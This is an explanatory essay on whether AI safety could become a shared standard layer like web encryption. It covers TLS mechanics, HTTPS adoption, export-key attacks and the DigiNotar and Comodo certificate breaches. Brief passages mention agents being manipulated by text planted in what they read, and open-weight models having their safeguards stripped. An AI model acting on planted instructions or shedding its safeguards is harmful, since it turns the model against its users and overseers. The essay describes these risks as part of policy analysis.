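# Could AI safety become a shared standard layer, as encryption did on the web?

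## How web encryption works and what an AI counterpart would need

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts a connection between two computers and checks who is at the other end. Ordinary web traffic follows a format called HTTP, and HTTP carried over TLS is called HTTPS, the "https" at the front of a web address. The browser company Netscape developed the first versions of TLS in the 1990s under the name Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). For years its main users were banks and online shops, but browsers now use it for almost every page they load.

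AI has no equivalent to TLS. A company that builds a large AI model mostly decides for itself which safeguards to add. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful behaviour by an AI system, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, or a permission check before a program spends its user's money. Safeguards vary between developers, and outsiders often have little means of checking them. A safety layer would be a set of safeguards in a common form that many developers use and outsiders can check. It is an open question whether AI can have such a layer, and whether it could become as hard to avoid as TLS now is on the web.

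Some of the largest AI developers are already acting as if safety could become a shared standard layer. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, helped found the Appia Foundation, an industry body that will write criteria for assessing AI systems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that the work could help supply a "critical missing trust layer", in which third parties check whether AI products conform to standards. Three months later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, described reported plans by the three companies for a body of their own, modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for a security layer around AI programs, likens its framework to the way HTTPS secures HTTP.

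TLS guarantees less than many of its users think, and its narrow scope is a big part of why it works.

### One visit to a bank's website

Suppose a customer types bank.example into a browser. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, July 2026) sets out what the customer's computer and the bank's must do next.

The browser first sends a greeting containing a fresh random number, a list of the TLS versions and encryption methods the browser supports, and usually the browser's half of a key exchange. The bank's server picks a version and a method that both sides support and replies with its own half of the exchange. If the two have no method in common, the server must end the connection.

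The key exchange lets a browser and a server that have never communicated before agree on a shared secret, even if others are listening. In the classic version, Diffie-Hellman, both sides use a prime number *p* and a base *g*, which are public. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g^a* after division by *p*. The server picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder of *g^b*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again. Both get the same result, the remainder of *g^(ab)*.

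A toy example has *p* = 23 and *g* = 5. The browser picks 4 and sends 5^4 mod 23, which is 4. The server picks 3 and sends 5^3 mod 23, which is 10. The browser computes 10^4 mod 23 and the server computes 4^3 mod 23, and both get 18. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 4 and 10, but not 18. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could find the secrets by trial and error. Real connections use enormous numbers or points on an elliptic curve, and no publicly known method can find those secrets fast enough on an ordinary computer. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the shared number, and everything after the server's greeting is encrypted.

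At this point the browser shares a secret with another computer but has not verified whose computer it is. A criminal running the café's wireless network could have answered in the bank's place.

The server sends a certificate, which states that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given web domain or organisation. A certificate authority, an organisation whose signature browsers and operating systems accept, has signed the certificate. The key is the public half of a pair. The server keeps the private key secret and uses it to make digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key in the certificate.

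In practice, a chain of signatures connects the bank's certificate to the authority. The authority keeps its most valuable key, the root key, out of daily use. It uses that key to sign an intermediate certificate, whose holder can then sign other certificates on the authority's behalf. The browser follows the signatures from the bank's certificate to the intermediate and then to a root certificate that it already stores. It also checks that the bank's certificate names bank.example and has not expired. Rescorla treats the detailed validation rules as outside the scope of TLS and advises only that whoever chooses the trusted roots should do so "very carefully". Browser makers make that choice, and the whole system depends on it.

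A good certificate is not enough, because certificates are public and an impostor can copy the bank's. The server must therefore also use its private key to sign a digest of the conversation so far, including both halves of the key exchange. The browser checks this signature with the public key from the certificate and must end the connection if the check fails. An impostor without the private key cannot produce the signature. An impostor who sits between the browser and the bank cannot pass along a genuine one either, because the bank will have signed a conversation containing the impostor's half of the key exchange instead of the browser's. Finally, each side sends a checksum that only a holder of the new keys could compute, which confirms that they agree on the keys and on every message.

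The customer's password crosses the network only at this point. TLS splits the traffic into records and protects each one separately, so a record altered in transit fails its check. Each new session uses new secrets for the key exchange, so a thief who steals the bank's private key next year cannot use it to decrypt traffic recorded today, provided that both sides have erased the session keys.

The browser has now established that the other end holds the private key matching the certificate for bank.example, and that nobody on the path can read the traffic or change it unnoticed. Rescorla intends both properties to hold even against an attacker who controls the entire network. An observer can still see how much data passes, unless the two ends pad it. Usually only the server proves its identity, which is why the bank then asks for a password.

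TLS does not establish that the bank is honest, or that it is a bank. A fraudster who registers a lookalike domain can get a valid certificate for it. Writing for Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that was about to start issuing free certificates, Aas (2015) explained in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that an ordinary certificate ties a key to a domain and carries no information about the site's reputation, real-world identity or safety. Some certificates also name an organisation whose identity the authority has checked, but a verified name is not evidence of good conduct either. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026) reported on more suspected fakes, all properly encrypted. Many users have long mistaken the browser's padlock for a promise that a site is trustworthy.

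### Who does what

Four parties make this work. The website obtains a certificate, installs it and bears the cost.

The certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the website's domain. Often, it gives the applicant a long random value to place at an agreed spot on the site, then fetches it. The authority can also revoke a certificate, declaring it invalid before it expires, for instance after a thief has copied the private key. Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs of issued certificates, lets anyone spot a false one.

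The browser checks a site's certificate when it connects. It relies on a root program, the rules and staff a browser or operating system maker uses to decide which certificate authorities its software trusts. If the check fails, the browser stops and warns the user or refuses to connect.

Two organisations fill the fourth role, that of standards body. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers in which governments have no formal role, publishes the TLS standard. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of certificate authorities and software makers, writes the rules for issuing certificates. Neither can compel anyone to comply. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* states in its opening paragraph that the rules are not mandatory for authorities until the makers of browsers and similar software adopt and enforce them.

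Web encryption divides the work among separate parties, though it looks like a single technology. The browser can refuse a connection, but its maker neither pays for the certificate nor vouches for the website. The browser maker loses little by rejecting one bad certificate, whereas the authority that sold it would lose a customer.

### Four conditions

TLS meets four conditions that an AI safety layer would probably need to meet too. They are a working test inferred from the machinery above, and no standards body has set them. Someone who weighed the history differently might choose other conditions.

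First, TLS rests on a precise claim that is either true or false. An authority that issues a certificate warrants, in the CA/Browser Forum's wording, that it followed a procedure for verifying that the applicant had the right to use the domain or had control of it. Aas shows the problems with a broader claim, such as a promise that the site is free of fraud. Authorities do not monitor what websites publish, and a page can change far faster than anyone can issue or revoke a certificate. Worse, the thousands of authorities that browsers trusted had no common standard for spotting fraud, so a criminal turned down by one could try the next, and in his view the protection would be only as good as the worst authority.

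"This AI system is safe" looks much more like the bigger claim. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that AI standards likewise become useful once someone has turned broad aims into defined technical requirements, common tests and evidence. That may be harder for AI than for payments. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural assurance, which judges a system by how it behaves, cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. If so, the options are to make smaller claims or find other kinds of evidence.

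The second condition is an automatic check that takes little computing power. A computer can verify a signature in a tiny fraction of a second, without judgement, and every correctly built browser gets the same answer. Tests of AI models lack these properties. OpenAI lists what a trustworthy outside evaluation increasingly has to disclose: which system the testers examined, what tools it could use, what software ran the test, how the testers tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they had, and how they validated the results. These details are listed because changing any of them can change the outcome.

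TLS suggests a partial way round this problem. The authority does the slower check once, and the browser then verifies only the authority's signature. An AI tester could likewise sign a report, and other software could check the signature in an instant. But the signature would prove only who wrote the report, without making the test any better, and the report would go out of date. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, point out that developers frequently update the models underneath AI products, so the weaknesses an attacker can exploit shift within months. Control of a domain changes less often, yet the rules have capped the life of a new certificate at 200 days since March 2026.

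Third, there is an enforcer, a party that can refuse a connection, sale or listing that doesn't meet a standard. Browsers are unusually well placed to do this because a handful of them stand between nearly every user and nearly every website. AI has several possible enforcers, such as app stores, cloud companies, large customers and governments, but none of them stands between every user and every model. Open-weight models make enforcement even harder because their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without involving a third party.

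The last condition is that everyone gains from using the same format. Every browser can connect to a website that supports TLS. If the site used encryption it had invented itself, no browser could connect to it, however good the encryption was. Economists call this a network effect, and Bucknall and colleagues find it both in internet protocols and in the newer protocols that connect AI programs to other software. The effect is much weaker for some safeguards. A developer who writes a private filter for dangerous requests loses no customers, because the filter does not have to work with anyone else's.

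Network effects also favor whichever format spreads first, whether or not it is secure. Bucknall and colleagues warn that AI protocols could build up security debt as the early internet did, with flaws becoming harder to fix as more software depends on them. A shared format therefore helps safety only if it already includes safety measures when it spreads, or if someone has enough power to force them in later.

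### Format, requirement and mandate

People who call for AI standards may have any of three things in mind, and the web has had all three.

A common format is an agreed way of doing something, such as TLS. The IETF publishes the TLS specification, and no rule requires programmers to follow it, but software that doesn't follow it can't connect to software that does.

A common requirement is a condition that parties must meet to keep something they want. The CA/Browser Forum's rules become one when browser makers enforce them, because a certificate authority that breaks them can lose its place in the browser and, as a result, most of its business. A legal mandate is a requirement backed by the state. For example, Bucknall and colleagues recount that the US government ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

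Having one of the three does not guarantee the others. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used common format for connecting AI programs to tools, sets out how they exchange messages, but its spread does not by itself oblige anyone to behave safely. A requirement can also exist without a format or a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. All six accepted the same commitments, but the system is still one of self-regulation. A "morally binding" promise does not establish who would withhold what from a company that broke it. A legislature can order developers to manage their risks before anyone has agreed on a format for showing that they have done so.

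### Four candidates for an AI safety layer

Proposals for an AI counterpart to TLS fall roughly into four groups, which differ in what they check and at what point.

**Filters on inputs and outputs** are programs, often smaller AI models, that check users' requests or the main model's answers and block material in forbidden categories. Developers could share the filter, the list of categories, or a database of known bad material. A filter estimates whether a text is harmful, so it will sometimes block harmless text and allow harmful text, whereas a signature check gives a definite answer.

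**Labels on content.** A label records where an image, video or text came from and whether AI was used to make it. It can be signed data attached to the file or a hidden pattern within it, called a watermark. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes OpenAI, develops a common format for signed labels. This candidate borrows most directly from certificates and shares their limit, since a valid signature shows who signed a file but not whether the picture is truthful.

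**Identity and permissions for agents.** An AI agent is an AI system that can use software tools to take actions, such as sending emails, changing files or making purchases, as well as produce text. A shared layer could let a website or tool check which agent is calling, for whom it acts and what it may do. The US standards agency NIST has backed a concept paper on the subject. Bucknall and colleagues consider these checks essential but probably not sufficient, because an attacker can still manipulate the model with text planted in the material it reads, much as a phishing site can deceive a person over a working TLS connection.

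**Shared evidence of testing** is proof that someone has examined a model or product against a written standard. This process is called conformity assessment and often involves an outside body. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Appia plans to let companies that build on a supplier's model reuse the supplier's evidence, so that each company assesses only its own part. TRACE, another Linux Foundation project, is a specification for evidence from the hardware itself about how an AI agent ran. The Linux Foundation lists the chipmakers AMD and Intel among TRACE's supporters.

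## Encryption available but little used, 1994 to 2013

By 2000 the web had a common format for encryption and the main browsers supported it, but most websites still went without it for well over a decade. Browsers loaded unencrypted pages without a warning, so nobody was enforcing the use of encryption, and a site that took no payments had little reason to spend money on it.

### From a payment tool to a standard

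In 1994 Netscape was giving away its browser and hoping to sell web servers. Online shopping would grow only if customers felt safe sending their card numbers over the internet. Columbia University's *TLS*, a set of lecture slides, describes the options Netscape had to reject. Encrypting all the traffic leaving a computer meant changing the operating system, whose makers had no reason to help a small start-up. Digitally signed purchases would have given merchants strong evidence in a dispute, but banks and shops had no way to process the signatures. Netscape therefore put the encryption into the two programs it controlled, its browser and its server. The slides describe this as architecturally the worst solution but the only feasible one.

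Netscape never released SSL 1.0. It shipped version 2.0 in 1995 and replaced it a year later with 3.0, which fixed some security flaws. Microsoft had meanwhile written its own similar protocol, PCT, which generally annoyed the rest of the industry, according to O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol*. Two rival formats could have split the web, but the IETF took over SSL, published a variant as TLS 1.0 in 1999, and added the specification for HTTPS in 2000.

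SSL also beat SET, a more ambitious standard for card payments backed by Visa, Mastercard, IBM, Microsoft and Netscape itself. Fox (2002), writing from Microsoft in *Internet TAO*, attributed this to SSL's simplicity, Netscape's lead in the market, a specification that anyone could implement, and impatience to get internet commerce working. SSL allowed customers, as well as shops, to prove their identity with certificates, but issuing one to every user would have been enormously expensive and the industry couldn't agree on who should do it, so shops settled for passwords.

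### Why most sites did without it

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, reported that a certificate cost from $20 to almost $1,000. Encryption also used a significant amount of a server's computing power. Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 server certificates in use, when there were 40 million registered .com names. Many of those names had no website, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that only a tiny minority of sites had a certificate.

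Encryption was also hard to set up. An administrator had to generate a key, buy a certificate for it, install both and choose secure settings. In *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues ran experiments with 28 knowledgeable participants and interviewed seven security auditors. They concluded that the process was far too complex even for people who knew the field, and that the difficulties led to weak configurations. The study took place after Let's Encrypt had begun giving certificates away, so free certificates had not made setup easy.

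HTTPS mainly benefited a site's visitors rather than its owner. If an eavesdropper in a café watched what a visitor read on a newspaper's site, the newspaper lost nothing. Online shops adopted HTTPS because Visa and Mastercard required it, and banks adopted it too, but for years it hardly spread further. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all.

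Even sites that paid for encryption were only partly protected. When a customer typed bank.example, the browser first tried plain HTTP, and the bank's server then redirected it to the encrypted address. An attacker on the network could block the redirect and serve a fake, unencrypted page. The customer had to notice that the encryption was missing, which Ozment and Schechter say had proved too hard for most people. The browser couldn't treat a missing certificate as a sign of attack, because nearly all legitimate sites lacked one. The bank's security therefore depended partly on how many other sites used encryption.

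### A small model of adoption

Suppose each user gives up 3 units of value to adopt a protocol and receives 10 times the share of other users who have already adopted it. If that share is *x*, adoption is worthwhile when 10*x* > 3, or when *x* is above 30%. A new adopter would end up 1 unit worse off at 20% and 1 unit better off at 40%. If everyone adopted, each user would be 7 units better off, but nobody wants to go first because the first adopter would lose 3.

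Ozment and Schechter call this the bootstrapping problem and describe six ways to overcome it. Each one changes a different part of the sum:

| Intervention | Change in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate for everyone | Users who stay out pay a fine of 4 | Adoption pays even for the first user |
| Mandate for some | 35% of users have to adopt | The benefit for the rest is now 3.5, so they follow |
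| Bundling | The protocol comes with a feature worth 2 to each adopter | The threshold falls to 10% |
| Adoption inside one organisation | Staff mostly contact each other, so nearly everyone who matters to them adopts at once | The organisation gains without waiting for outsiders |
| Coordination | Users who make up 35% agree to switch together | They gain, and the rest follow |
| Subsidy | The cost falls from 3 to 1 | The threshold falls to 10% |

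The 30% figure depends heavily on assuming that the benefit rises in a straight line. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. With the same cost of 3 and maximum benefit of 10, their formula gives a threshold below 0.1%. The model helps show what an intervention does, but it is a poor way to estimate a real tipping point.

The card companies' rules were a mandate for some users. In the model, such a mandate can lead everyone else to adopt, but these rules did not. Ozment and Schechter argue that this was because the rules never pushed HTTPS past its tipping point. The simple model also fits HTTPS badly, for two reasons. In the model, a lone adopter gets no benefit, but a website that encrypts on its own does gain something, because browsers already support HTTPS and eavesdroppers can no longer read its customers' passwords. The model also treats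 all adopters as interchangeable, although a gardening blog gets very little from a bank's decision to encrypt.

In a version closer to HTTPS, each site benefits from its own encryption and gains a little more when other sites adopt it. If encrypting costs 3, a shop that gains 5 by encrypting alone adopts immediately. A blog gains 1 alone and at most 1 more if every other site encrypts, so it won't adopt however many shops do. The blog will encrypt only if the cost falls or it faces a penalty for not encrypting. Free certificates eventually lowered the cost, and browser warnings penalized sites that didn't encrypt.

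Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for controlling a distant computer, was much easier to introduce. An organisation could switch its own machines and get almost the full benefit at once, and the new command worked much like the ones it replaced. IPsec, a set of standards for encrypting any internet traffic, also caught on within organisations, as a way to connect staff to their employer's network, but Ozment and Schechter found that this did little to increase its use elsewhere.

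### Three more slow standards

Like HTTPS, IPv6 was slow to spread. The IETF standardised it in 1998 to replace IPv4, the older system of internet addresses. The two are not directly compatible, so an early adopter has to pay for the new system while still dealing with the old one. After 28 years, IPv6 serves around 50% of internet users, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the Domain Name System (DNS), has done worse. The DNS is the directory that turns a name such as bank.example into a numerical address. Ozment and Schechter had hoped that DNSSEC would help other security protocols to spread. A domain could have published a signed statement that it supported encryption, and a browser could then have safely rejected any unencrypted page in that domain's name. But DNSSEC had a bootstrapping problem of its own, because the signatures help only users whose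 software checks them, and checking is of little use until many domains sign. One of the engineers leading the IETF's work on DNS also saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for the registries, the organisations that run endings such as .com. The current version of DNSSEC dates from 2005, and its adoption is still in single digits.

Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) protects the system by which networks tell each other where to send traffic. It lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce them, so that others can detect false announcements. RPKI only recently reached 50% coverage. The three standards' percentages measure different things and can't be ranked, but the technology for all three has worked for years. Bucknall and colleagues blame the delays on coordination problems and on upfront costs for whoever adopts a standard first.

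### The official standard that lost

One possible remedy for such delays is a mandate, which governments tried for basic network protocols. In the 1980s the main rival to TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that carries internet traffic, was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). International standards bodies developed OSI with support from the European Community, national telephone administrations and large manufacturers including IBM. Governments in both the US and Europe mandated its use.

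The OSI committees set out to write complete specifications before anyone had built the software. They had to reconcile many competing interests, and Bucknall and colleagues describe the resulting standards as so complex that vendors struggled to build products that worked together. The IETF expected proposals to come with working implementations and revised them after testing. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email that ran over TCP/IP. The mandates faded, and OSI disappeared from use except for X.509, a format that TLS certificates still use.

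TCP/IP also had a large and growing base of users in universities, so OSI might have lost even with better software. TCP/IP had benefited from a mandate too. On 1 January 1983 the operators of ARPANET, the US military-funded network that preceded the internet, permanently switched off its old protocol, leaving TCP/IP as the only option. This mandate succeeded where the OSI mandates failed, probably because TCP/IP already worked and the operators controlled the network.

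Working technology is not enough to create a standard either. In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen in. According to the think tank New America, the government planned to make the chips a standard by buying them in bulk. Two of the 320 public comments officials received were favourable. Many critics did not trust the government to hold the keys, and by mid-1994 the plan was effectively dead.

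### Export limits and their aftermath

The US government had more success in weakening encryption through export controls. Until 1994, each export of encryption software needed its own licence, as though it were a weapon. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *From Clipper to Key Recovery* (2005), the only algorithm then generally approved was the RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In August 1995, two teams in Europe independently broke the export version of Netscape's SSL, using clusters of workstations for eight days. A few months later, a researcher at MIT broke it with a single machine.

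In 1996 the government compromised by letting companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to add, within two years, a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that a purpose-built machine could break a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any key length to most non-government customers abroad, after a technical review.

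By then the limits were part of the standard. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included "export" modes, in which the keys for agreeing on a shared secret had at most 512 bits. These keys are longer than 40 bits because attackers have much faster methods than trying every value. Browsers later stopped asking for the export modes, but many servers kept them for compatibility with old software. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* (Heninger and Halderman, 2016) reports that 36.7% of the 14 million sites with trusted certificates still supported export keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, in March 2015.

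That month researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between the browser and the server altered the browser's greeting so that it asked for the export mode. The server replied with a weak 512-bit key, and because of a programming error, most major browsers accepted it even though they had not requested it. The attacker then had to split the key's public number into its two prime factors. In 1999 this had taken seven months and hundreds of computers, but Heninger and Halderman put the time at under six hours on a modern cluster. Servers often reused the same weak key for days or months, so the attacker could break it in advance. Breaking the key also let the attacker forge the closing checksums, which would otherwise have exposed the tampering.

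Logjam followed in May 2015 and exploited a flaw in TLS itself. In the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the server signed the prime number it had chosen, but the signature did not cover which mode was in use. An attacker could therefore pass off a 512-bit export prime as an ordinary choice. Most of the work in breaking such an exchange depends only on the prime, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of preparation, they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. In early 2015 the attack worked against 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains. Shared defaults had made encryption easier to deploy, but they also let an attacker reuse one calculation against thousands of targets.

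Browser makers fixed the FREAK error and began rejecting short primes, and within a year support for the RSA export mode fell to about 2% of trusted sites. Adrian and colleagues argue that officials had meant only the US National Security Agency to be able to break the export keys, and that two decades of better algorithms and hardware allowed many others to break them too. The weak modes also endangered users who had never needed them, because an attacker could make a victim's connection use them. An AI safety standard could run the same risk if its designers added a weaker setting to satisfy one government or group of developers, and products kept accepting that setting after the original reason for it was gone.

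## Break-ins at certificate authorities and the move to public logs, 2011 to 2018

The attacks on export keys broke the encryption. An eavesdropper with a false certificate doesn't need to, because the victim's browser will set up a properly encrypted connection to the eavesdropper's computer. In 2011 intruders obtained false certificates from two authorities, Comodo and DigiNotar, and somebody used one of DigiNotar's to spy on Gmail users in Iran.

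### Any authority could vouch for any site

Browsers in 2011 came with a list of trusted certificate authorities and treated nearly all of them alike. A small Dutch company that had never dealt with Google could sign a certificate for google.com, and most browsers would accept it as readily as Google's own. A bank that bought its certificate from a careful authority was still exposed, because an attacker could get another certificate in the bank's name from a careless one.

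If browsers accept 100 authorities, and each has an independent 1% chance of being broken into in a given year, the chance that at least one is broken into that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Over five years, it passes 99%. The 1% is an invented figure, but even if every authority were ten times safer, the yearly chance would still be almost 10%. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had 54 authorities to write to in 2011, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. With 54 authorities and a 1% risk each, the yearly chance is 42%.

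Some authorities are less careful than others, which raises the chance of at least one break-in. If 99 of the 100 have a risk of 0.5% and the last has a risk of 50.5%, the average is still 1%, but that chance rises to 70%. Break-ins are also not independent, since one attacker may try the same methods on several authorities. This lowers the chance of any break-in in a given year but raises the chance of several together.

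### Comodo's partner

An attacker could also get fraudulent certificates by breaking into a company that was not itself an authority. Comodo, one of the largest authorities, let partner firms check applicants and order certificates on its behalf. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) describes how an attacker got into one user account at one partner, created a new login and ordered nine certificates. They covered seven names, including the login pages of Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft, Google's mail service, and the site where Firefox users download add-ons. The attacker did this without reaching Comodo's own systems or keys.

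Comodo revoked all nine certificates as soon as it discovered them. It could confirm only that the attacker had received one of them, for Yahoo's login page. When someone first tested that certificate, Comodo's server already reported it as revoked. New controls stopped a further attempt on a reseller's account eleven days later.

Comodo concluded that a state was probably behind the attack. Most of the traffic came from Iran, the targets were communication services rather than banks, and the certificates were useful only to someone who could also redirect internet traffic. This evidence is circumstantial. In September a person who said he was 21 claimed responsibility for the attacks on both Comodo and DigiNotar.

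### Five weeks inside DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a joint venture of Dutch notaries. By 2011 it belonged to the American company Vasco and sold ordinary website certificates, electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for the Dutch government's own scheme, PKIoverheid. The fullest account of the break-in is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT, whose investigators copied the disks of 265 systems. It traces the first intrusion, on 17 June 2011, to DigiNotar's public web servers.

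From there the intruder moved into the office network and, on 1 July, reached the part of the network that held the eight servers for issuing certificates. Those servers had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder relayed traffic through machines he or she already controlled and worked on the servers through an ordinary remote-desktop window. The intruder first tried to issue a certificate on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. The last traces date from 24 July, more than five weeks after the intruder first got in.

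DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware device, and staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. The device protects keys from theft, but an intruder who controls the server can make it sign data while a key is active. Some of DigiNotar's servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which they could do only with an active key. Hoogstraaten and colleagues took this as evidence that keys had been available for the intruder to use.

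Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, and Prins (2011) listed the names on them in an interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*. Of these, 26 were for \*.google.com, which covers every address directly under google.com. Others were for Facebook, Skype, Twitter, the CIA, and the British and Israeli intelligence services. Another 187 imitated the names of other authorities' root certificates, though Prins believed they were ordinary certificates that could not sign others.

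Nobody knows whether 531 is the full number of fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar kept its issuance records on the servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted or altered some of those records, so there could have been other fraudulent certificates that the records didn't show. The software may also have allowed the intruder to copy a genuine certificate in every detail except the key. After the break-in, DigiNotar could not vouch for any certificate from the affected servers, including those it had issued legitimately.

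### The warning in Chrome

DigiNotar found out about the break-in on 19 July, when staff repaired an automated test and it showed certificates with no match in the office records. The company revoked the ones it could find but missed one for \*.google.com. It hired a security firm, did not tell the government, and believed by the end of the month that it had the incident under control.

On 4 August, DigiNotar's server began receiving large numbers of requests from computers in Iran to check whether that certificate was still valid. Many browsers made this check when they opened a secure page. The server returned "good" for any serial number that DigiNotar had not revoked, including numbers missing from its records, so the check offered no protection. Fox-IT later used the server's logs to estimate the scale of the attack. The requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran,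 and a sample of the rest consisted mainly of relays that hide a user's location. The number of people affected is less certain, because several people can share an address and some older browsers did not make the check.

The attacker most probably planted false answers in DNS servers, so that requests for Gmail went to the attacker's computer. The attacker could then have collected passwords, or the cookies that keep users logged in, and used them to read stored mail. Someone who can read a victim's mail can usually reset the victim's passwords on other services.

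For Google's own sites, Google's Chrome browser accepted only certificates that led back to keys on a short list, a technique called key pinning. DigiNotar's keys were not on the list, so Chrome blocked the page even though the certificate passed every ordinary test. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum, and others reported the same thing. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August, 50 days after the intruder made it.

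Hoogstraaten and colleagues note that only these reports from Chrome users revealed the spying. Most other websites had no such list in Chrome, so an attack on their users might have gone on much longer.

### What the auditors had passed

DigiNotar was subject to regular outside audits before the break-in. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review of the affair by the Dutch government's audit service, describes the requirements. A company had to pass an audit by an accredited firm before it could issue government certificates, then undergo a full audit every three years and a partial one every year. DigiNotar's most recent audit report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in, and the responsible ministry believed that an outside auditor had examined the company and found it satisfactory.

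But Prins found that all the certificate servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one username and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak enough for a computer to guess. The public web servers ran outdated software, and none of the servers that Fox-IT examined had antivirus protection. The certificate servers stood in a room shielded even against electronic eavesdropping, but there were strong signs that staff could reach them over the company's management network, which a visitor to the building would not have seen.

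Dirkx explains why the supervisors were unlikely to catch a poor audit, though he does not say what the auditor had tested. They relied heavily on the auditor's judgement and gave little weight to the depth of the audit, although some audits looked mainly at management procedures and others also at the technical setup. Auditors never came unannounced. The telecoms regulator, OPTA, normally asked for the audit report around August each year, and when the scandal broke it had not yet asked for the one from March.

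### Removing an authority that a country relied on

On 2 September Fox-IT told officials that it could not rule out false certificates in the government's own scheme. The safest course for internet users was for all browsers to reject everything DigiNotar had signed. But DigiNotar had issued tens of thousands of certificates, and Dutch organisations used many of them to link their computers to one another. Those links would fail too. Two ministers described the problem in a letter of 5 September, which is in the file *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. By then the interior minister had withdrawn the government's trust in DigiNotar at a press conference in the middle of the night, and the state had taken over the company's certificate systems.

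Microsoft planned a Windows update for 6 September that would block all of DigiNotar's certificates. Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, the official evaluation of the crisis response, reports that officials feared that ordinary payments would fail and asked Microsoft to wait. Microsoft hesitated because it did not want to look less safe than companies that had already acted. It agreed on 5 September, and Forstrom (2011) announced in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* that the update would reach the Netherlands a week late, though Dutch customers could install it by hand in the meantime. Microsoft then backed out of a joint press release with the government because the release might suggest that a state was steering its security decisions.

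The delay was less risky on newer versions of Windows, where Microsoft had already removed the two DigiNotar root certificates behind every false certificate it knew of. For another week, Dutch users of those versions were exposed mainly to false certificates that nobody had found yet.

The government used the week to replace certificates. It declared DigiD, the login that citizens use for public services, safe again on 6 September and sent seven teams of specialists to help municipalities. Lawyers still had about 13,000 certificates to replace, and the bar association went back to exchanging paper with the courts. IEEE Spectrum cites a press report that the government was telling citizens in general to return to pen and paper. On 16 September the ministers wrote to the Tweede Kamer again and reported that the update had caused only limited disruption. Online service counters had failed in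 a few municipalities, and a new on-board computer for taxis would arrive about six months late. DigiNotar went bankrupt four days after the letter.

Browser makers continued to trust Comodo, which had warned them at once and never lost control of its keys, while DigiNotar had hidden its break-in and could not list the certificates it had issued. The threat of removal is weakest against the authorities that the most people depend on. Comodo had far more customers than DigiNotar, so removing it would have cut off far more websites, and that may also have counted in its favour.

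### Better supervision or a different design

van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, blamed the disaster on a lack of oversight, too little attention to security, and the absence of a plan for limiting the damage. On this view the remedy is to supervise authorities properly. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* was more doubtful and asked whether the whole system might have to be replaced. It argued that a regulation the European Commission had proposed would not cure the systemic failures, because it mainly put website certificates under the framework that already covered legally binding signatures. DigiNotar had been a registered issuer of those signatures all along.

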